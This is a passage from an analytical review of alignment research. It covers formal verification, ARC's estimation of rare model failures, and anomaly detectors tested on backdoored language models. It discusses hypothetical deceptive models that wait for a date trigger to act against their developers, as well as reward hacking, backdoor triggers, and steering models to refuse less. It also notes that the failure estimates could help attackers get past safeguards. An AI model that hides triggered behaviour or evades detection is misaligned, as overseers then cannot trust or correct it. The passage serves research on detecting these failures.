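The engineers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was free of memory errors and would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that valid commands reaching the aircraft would eventually take effect. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed.

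In the next phase the engineers added an unverified camera application running on Linux and used seL4 to isolate it from the critical code. They gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux side. The red team destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not escape their partition or affect the flying. The safety pilot of the Boeing helicopter noticed no difference when the aircraft ran the new code. By the end of the programme, malware planted by a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

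The before-and-after tests are much better evidence than most security claims have, since the red team had succeeded against the original vehicles. But they do not isolate the effect of formal proof, because the engineers also replaced the quadcopter's processor, added authentication and rewrote code that originally had no security. A careful conventional rewrite would have closed some of the same holes, and HACMS did not test that alternative. DARPA staff also co-wrote the account, and six weeks without a successful attack does not show that no attack exists.

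CompCert, the other system that persuaded DARPA, is a cleaner comparison. It is a verified compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, and it took three person-years to build. The computer scientist John Regehr tested C compilers with automatically generated programs and reported 325 bugs. Those in CompCert came from an unverified part and from a faulty model of the hardware. After six years of computing time, he had found no case where the verified part produced wrong code, but he had found such cases in every other compiler he tested.

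### What AI has done to the cost of proof

In 2017 few organisations could do work like this. Fisher and colleagues cited a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. They advised against verifying existing code because it was easier to write a program and its proof together. Companies often chose checks that took less effort. Engineers at Amazon Web Services searched models of their systems for rare design errors. Facebook used an automatic tool that could check a code change in under ten minutes, but it proved only the absence of two kinds of bug.

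AI has since reduced the need for scarce experts. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the formal-methods company Galois was surprised to find that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps by itself, though it still needed him as a "project manager". Claude's library proofs and DeepMind's Signal proof both covered code that people already used, the kind of work the HACMS veterans had advised against.

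These newer proofs deserve trust mainly where people have checked their assumptions. Encryption is a good place to start because the algorithms have precise mathematical definitions. But if the processor definitions that DeepMind's agents wrote contain a mistake, a proof based on them could be correct and still not apply to the real chip. CompCert had a bug in its processor definitions. Claude's proofs cover particular security properties, and a library can have those and still return wrong answers. For both reasons, the new results do not show how much work it would take today to prove a whole microkernel correct.

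### The gap between specification and intent

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work shifts to deciding what to prove. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that appears twice. A program can provably do either, but the proof does not show which one the user wanted.

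Experts also miss mistakes in specifications. One AI-written specification for finding the elements common to two lists required the answer to contain only elements found in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but it didn't require the answer to include every shared element. An empty list therefore satisfies it, as it did the incomplete sorting specification.

An automatic check can catch this error by corrupting the output in a correct input-output pair and testing whether the specification rejects it. Here, removing an element from a correct answer would expose the flaw. Such checks found five faulty specifications or labels that human reviewers had missed. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) lists related checks for AI-written code, which look for guarantees that are missing or trivially true and for commands that skip the proof.

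These methods still need someone who knows the right answer. Lahiri puts the user in that role. A system called TiCoder finds inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and has the user judge whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

How much this helps depends on the property. A compiler is correct if the compiled program behaves as the original did, which takes one sentence to write down. A microkernel needs a much longer specification, which Fisher and colleagues give as one reason why seL4 took more work to verify than CompCert. A user can quickly say what removing duplicates should mean. But no single user can settle what counts as harm, because people disagree about it and most of the relevant effects happen outside the computer. The HACMS engineers handled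 this by choosing a narrower property, that the helicopter stays inside a set area. This property is valuable, but a helicopter can hurt people without leaving the area.

Even with an agreed definition of harm, alignment researchers would still struggle to prove useful guarantees about large neural networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work the nonprofit supported on proving how accurate a very small network is. A proof that checks every input gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long, and shorter proofs guarantee less. ARC concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between a network's parts, including interactions that don't matter, so the guarantee becomes too weak to use. ARIA's 2024 plan tried to avoid the problem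 by verifying narrow controllers instead of general-purpose models. seL4 avoids it because its developers designed the code to be verified.

### Who would have paid for it anyway

Despite these limits, verified software is useful without an alignment plan. CompCert has a commercial version, industry has adopted seL4, and defence agencies pay for aircraft that are hard to hijack. Success is also easy to recognise, since a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a red team gets in or fails to. A verified compiler works without a world model, gatekeeper or international agreement. seL4 illustrates this independence, because one team finished it and DARPA then built a different programme on it.

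The tools can also speed up AI progress, which some people in alignment would consider a drawback. A proof checker automatically determines whether a model's answer is right, so developers can use it for training, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* does with Dafny. Anthropic reports that writing Lean also seems to help Claude prove new results.

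Alignment funders paid for only a small part of this work, so they deserve only a small share of the credit or blame. Public research bodies in Australia and France produced seL4 and CompCert, and the US military paid for HACMS. Lean began at Microsoft, and a community of mathematicians built Mathlib. Meta created AutoformBench. Investors fund commercial firms such as Axiom. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom pairs journal papers with Lean proofs.

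People concerned about AI risk did contribute to this work. *Diversifying to Verify* (2026) credits DafnyBench to a team that included the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner on AI risk. It also lists Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, among the developers of Clover, a method for checking AI-written code. ARC supported the proofs about small networks, and ARIA is paying for its toolkit.

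Anthropic is hard to classify because its founders were worried about AI risk and it is now one of the leaders in automated proof. Crediting all its work to alignment would raise the total considerably, but its competitors were close behind. OpenAI announced its Lean-certified Navier–Stokes result in the same month as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and DeepMind's Signal proof followed in November. Claude's attempts at Fermat also failed until the agents switched to Prove2Me, a platform for organising large proofs that Columbia University researchers helped to build (DAPLab, 2026).

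The share of the value of seL4, CompCert and HACMS that depended on alignment funding is close to zero. At a rough guess, the tools of 2025 and 2026 would have arrived three to six months later without it. If people use them steadily for ten years, alignment funding accounts for 2.5% to 5% of their value. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a share of a quarter would require a delay of two and a half years, which is hard to believe when several large companies reached similar results within months of each other. Alignment funding probably matters more for work with few customers, such as specifications for AI agents or proofs about neural networks.

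## Estimating the probability of rare model failures

ARC concluded that proofs about large neural networks were unworkable, so it pursued the weaker goal of finding good estimates of how often a network will fail. It cares most about failures too rare to turn up in tests, and it calls the problem of working out how rare they are *low-probability estimation*.

Suppose a developer can test a model on only 10,000 inputs and sees no failures. The true failure rate could be 1 in 100,000, since a model that fails that often still passes such a test about nine times in ten. It could also be one in a trillion. If the model answers a million questions a day, the first rate would mean ten failures a day and the second about one every 2,700 years. More testing helps only slowly, because it takes about a million tests to see a one-in-a-million failure.

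ARC worries about tiny probabilities because they can rise sharply when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. An algorithm that examined the network might find the branch that checks the date without having to fool the model.

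### What each part of ARC's plan is for

ARC's plan, as one of its researchers described it in 2026, is a pipeline. Software monitors training and records structure as it forms in the weights. An algorithm turns that record into "advice" for an estimator. The estimator combines the advice with the weights and a description of the model's likely inputs. Further training then lowers the estimate.

| If this part is missing | The rest could still |
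|---|---|
| Estimator that works from weights | Do very little, since the other parts exist to supply it or to use its results |
| Detection of structure during training | Estimate the behaviour of untrained networks, which nobody deploys |
| Handling of real-world inputs | Estimate failure rates on inputs with a mathematical definition, such as board games or simulations |
| Definition of good behaviour | Reduce whatever failures an existing detector can recognise |
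| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Do most of what ARC wants |

ARC wants to detect structure during training because a finished model's weights might be too opaque to inspect. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs, and the same might be true of a model's weights. Watching the structure form might avoid this problem, but ARC has not developed the idea far. Its researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

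The neglected definition of good behaviour has a crude substitute. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests building a "catastrophe detector" from several copies of a current AI model, which would investigate another model's outputs for anything suspicious. A model smarter than the detector could fool it. A developer with the first three parts and such a detector would have a useful safety tool, but not a solution to the problem ARC set out to solve.

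### Multiplying small probabilities

ARC hopes to estimate the probability of events nobody has observed by breaking each one into less rare events. In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if an output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

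Three million runs would usually be too few. A million runs will miss a one-in-a-million event 37% of the time, so at least one of the three counts would be zero about 75% of the time, making the final estimate zero. Thirty million runs would give a usable estimate and are still a negligible fraction of 10¹⁸.

The estimate depends far more on whether the three events are independent than on the number of runs. If they always happen together, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. Testing can't confirm that events this rare are independent, so analyzing the network is essential.

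### Two methods for language models

ARC first tried low-probability estimation on language models in 2024. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two families of methods.

*Importance sampling* is a standard statistical method that draws samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then weights them to correct for the change in distribution. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version is 1,000 times as likely to give each harmful answer, so it gives one in every ten tries. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful answer, because the original model was that much less likely to give it. The estimate is 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers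 from the original model, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

In practice every sample has its own correction factor, and a few huge factors can ruin the estimate. This happens when the altered distribution concentrates on a small part of the cases that matter and rarely samples the rest. Hilton describes the task as making the rare cases common while keeping them representative. An attacker has an easier task because they need only one bad input.

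Wu and Hilton altered the inputs without changing the model. One version of their method used the network's gradients to estimate how strongly each token would promote the target output, and raised the token's probability accordingly. The other started from a random input and repeatedly swapped tokens, favouring swaps that made the target more likely. It generated the swaps with a technique for finding adversarial prompts.

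*Activation extrapolation* is closer to ARC's own ideas. Wu and Hilton's best version ran the model on a batch of ordinary inputs and recorded the activations in its final hidden layer. They split each input's activations into two parts that were uncorrelated across the batch, one along a single chosen direction and the other containing everything else. They then combined each first part with every second part. For example, a red triangle and a blue circle would also give a blue triangle and a red circle. A batch of 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick makes it possible to count how many would produce the target output without checking each one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

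### How the two methods did

Wu and Hilton tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of input in which each token was random and independent of the others. They used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, which was the model giving a particular token, such as "tree", as its top prediction for the next token. They chose tokens for which the probability of this was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

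Each method could run the model 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. Plain sampling would usually miss even the most common of these tokens in that many runs. Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running the models 2³² times, about 4.3 billion. Even that many runs would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so these estimates are imprecise for the rarest tokens.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation was less accurate but did better than plain sampling, which did about as well as guessing a constant. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the model's internal activity also did badly, because the curve described typical cases well and rare ones poorly. Accuracy varied widely across the eight kinds of input.

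This was a negative result for ARC's approach, and a year later Hilton conceded that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, were "in the lead". But it was a weak test of what ARC hoped to do eventually. Activation extrapolation used only the last hidden layer, where a date check deep in the network might leave no visible trace until it fired. The label "black-box" is also loose, since importance sampling used gradients, which depend on the network's internals. A fairer reading is that ARC had not found a way to use the structure of a trained network, and that a well-known statistical method did better without it.

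### Matching random sampling

ARC then went back to simpler networks with a more precise goal. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a *mechanistic* algorithm, given a short explanation of a network's structure, can estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as accurately and in about the same computing time. Sampling with N runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The algorithm must have an error no larger than this in about the time N runs take, and the explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights.

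ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that the algorithm may not assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives about a million possible combinations, and a rough theoretical argument suggests that its average output is 0. If 100 random inputs all give 1, sampling gives an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic algorithm gives about 0.0001, because it has checked only 100 cases out of a million and has no explanation for why the others should agree. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that to exist, and the algorithm needs it to reach an estimate of 1.

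Knowing the structure can more than make up for this apparent handicap. Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 in 49% of cases, not the 50% that a simple argument predicts. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten inputs matter, the algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact answer.

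An explanation could also make the estimator accurate simply by containing the answer. ARC rules this out by testing the estimator on randomly chosen questions about the network, so the explanation can't list all the answers beforehand. Somebody also has to find the explanation. Under a stronger version of the conjecture, a second algorithm can build it alongside training in about the same time, which would roughly double the computation needed. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

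### Wide random networks

In 2025 ARC solved the problem for some purely mathematical cases, such as the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of several random planes. The next year it published a result for neural networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). (The Wu who co-wrote the 2024 paper is Gabriel Wu.) The task was to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain stack of layers, with random weights, as it has before training.

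Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's activity from the one before, up to the output, without running any inputs through the network. The simplest version tracks little more than averages. More accurate versions also track how the activities of two, three or four units vary together, using statistics called *cumulants*, so ARC calls the method *cumulant propagation*.

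For a network with layers n units wide, reaching an error of about ε by sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster, if the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, then tested the algorithm on ordinary networks 256 units wide. For the same amount of arithmetic, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The algorithm also often takes longer to run, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to unoptimised code.

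The test on rare events matters most for ARC's plan. Wu and colleagues gave their algorithm about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event with a probability below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat the alternatives they tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. On random networks, the methods therefore ranked in the opposite order from the 2024 experiment. The algorithm used the structure of the whole network, and its advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer.

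Deployed networks are trained, and training creates the kind of complicated dependence between units that the algorithm leaves out. ARC accepts that handling trained networks is "clearly essential" for practical use. It compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random and what remains is to update the estimate after each step of training. Wu and colleagues trained a very small network using their estimates in place of samples. It learned to imitate another small network, slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

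### Doubts about using it on real models

A former ARC researcher has raised several objections that would apply even if the estimators worked on trained networks. One is that a perfect analysis of the model might not reveal how properties of its prompts are correlated, because that depends on the people who write them. Suppose the estimator shows that a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely rude, false and pointless, and each of these properties appears in 2 out of 10,000 real prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 prompts in a trillion. But rude prompts may well be more likely to be false. If the three properties always occur together, the figure is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher.

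ARC replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that rude prompts tend to be false, the correlation is somewhere in its weights and the estimator should use it. That standard suits ARC's main fear, a model that waits for a good moment to act against its developers, because such a model needs some way of judging when the moment has come. It is much less helpful to a company that wants to know how often its chatbot will insult customers, since the chatbot has no need to know that about itself. It is also unclear what it means for a model to "know" a probability.

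ARC also replies, in its 2026 outline of the plan, that it is willing to learn about the inputs from samples. Training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers, whereas nobody has shaped the world's prompts that way. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre, a program can estimate the centre from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. This makes better use of the samples than running each one through the model and averaging the outputs. Real prompts don't follow a bell curve, and ARC says it has spent very little time on the problem.

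Another objection is that the most dangerous triggers could be so improbable that estimates of their probability can't be distinguished from noise. A model might behave perfectly until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number that nobody can factor today. Test inputs written now have practically no chance of containing those factors, so even a perfect estimator would return an extremely small probability, and training against it would hardly change the model.

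Hilton's partial answer is that people can define a set of inputs without being able to produce any of them. A tester could specify "inputs that contain the factors of this number", and an estimator that worked from the definition might still find the danger. For the model that waits for 2032, he suggests randomising the details that testers can't predict, such as the president's name, in the hope that some combination would cause the failure. Both approaches require guessing roughly what kind of trigger to look for. ARC accepts that the hardest cases will need something more sophisticated.

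The former researcher's greatest doubt is whether the estimates are possible. For example, the task might be to estimate the probability that a chatbot given ten random words writes at least 100 words and ends with a death threat. The chatbot could reach that ending in countless ways, and if it can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. When asked about complex, interactive failures, Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover models that write and run programs, which he called "kind of scarily ambitious".

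The objections are weaker if ARC uses the estimate as a training signal rather than as a prediction of how often the model will fail in use. Developers would look for inputs where the estimate is high and train the model until the estimate falls. A signal can be useful for training without being accurate, although training a model hard against an unreliable estimate may teach it to exploit the estimate's mistakes. The former researcher thinks this direction is promising and that tools much simpler than ARC's could make progress on it.

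### Who else estimates rare failures

ARC estimated how often random inputs lead a model to a given output when its response to each input is fixed. Most of the practical progress has come from people estimating something slightly different. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of requests got at least one harmful answer. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, so its errors could explain some of the rise. Even if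 every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests after 10,000 answers each.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 answers each time. They made an unsafe version of the model by *activation steering*, which here meant adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they blended the two or switched back to the original after the first few words. An automatic search picked the best settings. The estimates agreed well with brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

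They also showed that rewording a question can greatly change the estimate. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another AI system reworded the question, the chance rose to 19%. A sample of 10,000 answers is too small to confirm a probability of one in a million, but it can easily confirm a jump to 19%. They could also use estimates on 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%.

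In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri take Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed, and blend the two models' scores for each possible next word. If a blend weighted mostly toward the copy complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, and the next two blends, each closer to the original, comply 1% and 0.1% of the time, the trend suggests 0.01% for the blend after that. They extend this trend to the original model to estimate how often it complies.

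On requests that Qwen refused 100 times in a row, this method could tell which ones Qwen would accept at least once in 100,000 tries. It did so about as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling. The comparison is a little unfair to Angell and colleagues' method, because Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the unsafe copy without the blending and automatic search that made the original efficient. Pernice and Aranguri's test also measures how well a method ranks requests by risk, which is easier than estimating the probabilities accurately. They acknowledge that the straight-line trend is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

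Both papers cite Wu and Hilton, but neither uses ARC's method of reading estimates off the network. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a much older technique, as the 2024 experiment did. They alter the model, whereas Wu and Hilton altered the inputs, and they suggest that the two approaches could be combined. They also describe work by other groups. Jones and others (2025) forecast the worst answers a model will give after release, and Dorman and others (2026) use a different sampling method on a model trained to write children's stories. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) cites Angell and colleagues.

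### What ARC's finished pieces are worth so far

ARC has finished two components that outside researchers could use, and both run without the missing parts of the pipeline. The first is the set of estimation methods for small language models and the experiment that compares them. The second is the algorithm for wide random networks, which comes with proofs and published code.

It is hard to find anyone outside ARC using its methods. The later papers took the problem from ARC, or at least acknowledged ARC's work on it, but built their own tools. The 2024 experiment still has some value because it showed that importance sampling was the method to beat, and Pernice and Aranguri treated it that way.

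ARC's methods have so far done worse than the baselines on trained language models, where anyone testing for rare failures would choose importance sampling. The cumulant algorithm clearly beats the baselines on random networks, but nobody needs to check those for safety. Its value as a component depends almost entirely on whether somebody can extend it to trained networks, which is the next part of ARC's plan.

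Others would probably have built the practical tools without ARC. Engineers were publishing methods for estimating small failure probabilities in 2001, and other researchers developed activation steering. Jones and others published within months of Wu and Hilton, and two groups presented methods for language models at the same conference in 2026. If ARC sped up this work, it was probably by a few months, so its counterfactual share of ten years of steady use would be a few per cent. The share would be higher for alignment funding as a whole, because the UK government's AI Security Institute partly funded the work by Angell and colleagues through its Alignment Project, which also funded ARC's paper on random networks.

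ARC contributed more to the cumulant algorithm, although Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and others with a very similar approach in 2022. That approach tracked only averages and pairwise relationships, but it already worked on small trained networks that recognise handwritten digits. ARC added the higher-order statistics, the proofs and the evidence that the method can beat sampling. Few other people were trying to do this, so ARC would deserve most of the credit for whatever value the method turns out to have.

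Angell and colleagues point out that their estimates could help an attacker find prompts that get round a model's safeguards, because the attacker could follow small rises in the probability of a harmful answer long before the model gave one. The method needs access to the weights, so developers have the advantage with closed models, but anyone can run it on open ones.

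## Anomaly detectors and sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Researchers have also compared two other products of alignment research with simpler methods. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, the optional part of ARC's plan, is an alternative to ordinary methods of spotting unusual cases. *Sparse autoencoders* came out of the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and the main alternative to them is a simple classifier that takes minutes to train.

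### The diamond in the vault

ARC explained mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 with a story about a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model is excellent at predicting what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will be safe but can't tell from the predicted pictures, because they would look the same if a thief tampered with the cameras or left a good fake behind.

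ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at why the model predicts those pictures. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Researchers would start with situations in which the diamond really did stay put and look for an explanation, based on the model's weights, of why the model predicts a steady picture. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. For each new situation, software would check whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies, so the software could flag the case even if nobody had thought of that trick beforehand.

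Ordinary anomaly detection works on things people can measure. Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, gave the podcast host Daniel Filan the example of a factory that measures its widgets and rejects any that lie several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. ARC wanted to apply the same idea to a model's reasoning. The detector should flag an input only when the model handles it in an unusual way, however odd or innocent the input looks.

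The full version of the detector would have solved some of the hardest problems in alignment. Suppose a model checks the date before every action and plans to attack its developers from day 50, but its training ends on day 40. Any complete explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the detector raises an alarm before the model does anything, and nobody needs to know what the model was about to do. According to ARC's 2026 overview, a working detector would solve both this kind of deception and *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how people score it.

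The same rule would raise an alarm the first time a user mentioned the year 2024 to a model trained on earlier dates. Xu's answer applies when new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. He argued that after a million trusted cases, something new should turn up only about once in a million. This is too optimistic if the model uses many rare kinds of reasoning. The standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If a thousand kinds of reasoning each appeared once in the million, the false-alarm rate would be about one in 1,000.

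The problem is worse when the world changes. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who also doubted the rare-failure estimates, imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and an AI guard that saves the diamond by building its own swarm. Nothing like this happened in the trusted cases, so a detector would probably flag the successful defence. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi says he expected false alarms whenever a thief brought an unfamiliar drill, while his colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause them. He also points out that a scheming model may always act to gain power in the long run, in which case its betrayal would have the same explanation as its ordinary behaviour.

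ARC's proposed remedy relies on half-finished tampering looking inconsistent. If someone deletes half of a tamperer's actions, one camera may show the diamond and another may not, whereas deleting half of an honest guard's actions may leave the vault empty, but the cameras will all agree. Matolcsi thought this clever but found a case where it fails, and ARC had no solution to it. If a thief is also attacking the cameras, deleting half of an honest guard's defences leaves some cameras compromised, so the guard looks like a tamperer.

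In late 2022, about a third of ARC's research aimed to turn explanations into detectors. By June 2026, ARC's overview described this work as "mostly on the back burner". The researcher who wrote it could not describe how such a detector would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues still thought one was possible. ARC has therefore left a description of the problem but no algorithm that others could run.

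### Alice and Bob

Other people could still test simpler versions, and ARC suggested doing so on *backdoored* models. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does whatever an attacker trained it to do. Because the experimenters planted the backdoor, they know which outputs it caused and can easily score a detector.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a related test for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The group trained language models to answer questions as well as they could when the prompt named Alice, and to follow a fixed, unreliable rule when it named Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so you can't tell from the answer alone which method the model used, just as you can't tell from a picture of the diamond whether it is there.

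The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions, then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. It used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a case lies from the average trusted case, adjusting for how much each reading normally varies and how the readings move together. EleutherAI scored detectors by how often they ranked a random Bob case as more suspicious than a random Alice case. This detector averaged 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

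That score was partly an artefact, because every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice" and a detector could succeed by flagging prompts without it. EleutherAI therefore made up 16 names to use in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's, with different names for fitting and testing. This made the task harder on most of the question sets.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) then compared many detectors on the new version. Some used only the model's activations. Others used *attribution patching*, a quick way to estimate how much the answer would change if a component's activity were replaced, for example with its average. The second group comes closer to ARC's idea because it measures what caused the answer. The table gives average scores on two open models of similar size.

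| What the detector used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, compared with nearest trusted cases | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Effects on the answer, compared with nearest trusted cases | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe's accuracy, compared with nearest trusted cases | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, with a batch of unlabelled test cases available | 0.936 | 0.791 |

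EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. The mechanistic detectors were ahead by less than 0.01 on Mistral and behind on Llama. Access to a batch of test cases helped more than any theory about causes, but a company that needs to stop the first bad action cannot wait to collect a batch.

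On Mistral, the activation detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer as on questions where they differed. This is encouraging for ARC's idea, because the detectors were picking up something that the answers did not reveal. But that may have been the model's representation of which character it was playing, which is much easier to detect than a change in its reasoning.

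The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Llama's detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the five other subjects, which is close to guessing. In three of those five, Llama had never properly learned to act like Bob, so there was nothing to detect. But it had learned to do so for questions about city populations and text sentiment, and the detectors still failed.

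Even the better scores are too low for detecting rare dangers. If suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that scores 0.85 and flags 1% of normal cases catches about 20% of abnormal ones. If one case in 10,000 is abnormal, a million cases produce about 20 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might help where the stakes are low. In *MAD research update 2*, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and said it was giving the work a lower priority.

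### What ordinary detectors already do

ARC acknowledged that people were detecting backdoors and unusual inputs before it proposed its own anomaly detection method. STRIP perturbs an input and measures how much the model's predictions vary. Other methods for image models look for inconsistent behaviour when the image is corrupted, or brighten the pixels to amplify a trigger. More general methods measure how unusual a model's activations are, as EleutherAI's simple detectors did. Johnston and colleagues note that Bai and others used outlier detection in 2022 to reject harmful or unusual requests to a language model.

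These methods have limits too. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a Mahalanobis detector scored about 0.8 at spotting images altered to fool an ordinary image classifier, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images. Attackers can also train a model so that its activations look normal while it misbehaves, which defeats any detector that relies on activations.

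Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, try to avoid that weakness. They make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. For each copy, they measure how well it does on a small set of trusted examples and how strongly it still favours the original model's answer to the new input. If the model uses the same mechanisms for both, the two measurements will tend to rise and fall together. A backdoor has to use parts of the weights that hardly affect normal performance, or ordinary testing would expose it. Changes to those parts disturb the backdoor's answer but not the trusted ones, so the correlation is weak and the method flags the input.

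On a standard benchmark with seven backdoor attacks on image models and four datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a scale that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy, while the next best method averaged 0.83. On several kinds of backdoored language model, it scored at least 0.98 for detection on the scale EleutherAI used, even when attackers had disguised the activations. That is the best evidence so far that examining how a model produced an answer adds something to ordinary detection.

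The evidence is still about planted backdoors, and Keenan and colleagues describe their results on other kinds of anomaly as preliminary. ARC had suggested a harder contest in which the defender commits to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor. Success there would be stronger evidence about unknown threats. The method also takes a lot of compute to run as a permanent monitor, since every new input has to go through every altered copy of the model.

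ARC had limited influence on this method. Keenan and colleagues took the problem and its name from ARC, but they built their detector from *influence functions*, a statistical tool from the 1970s for measuring how individual data points affect a result. They needed no formal theory of explanation. Even without ARC, anyone who downloads a model from a stranger has reason to look for backdoors.

### Matolcsi's hope

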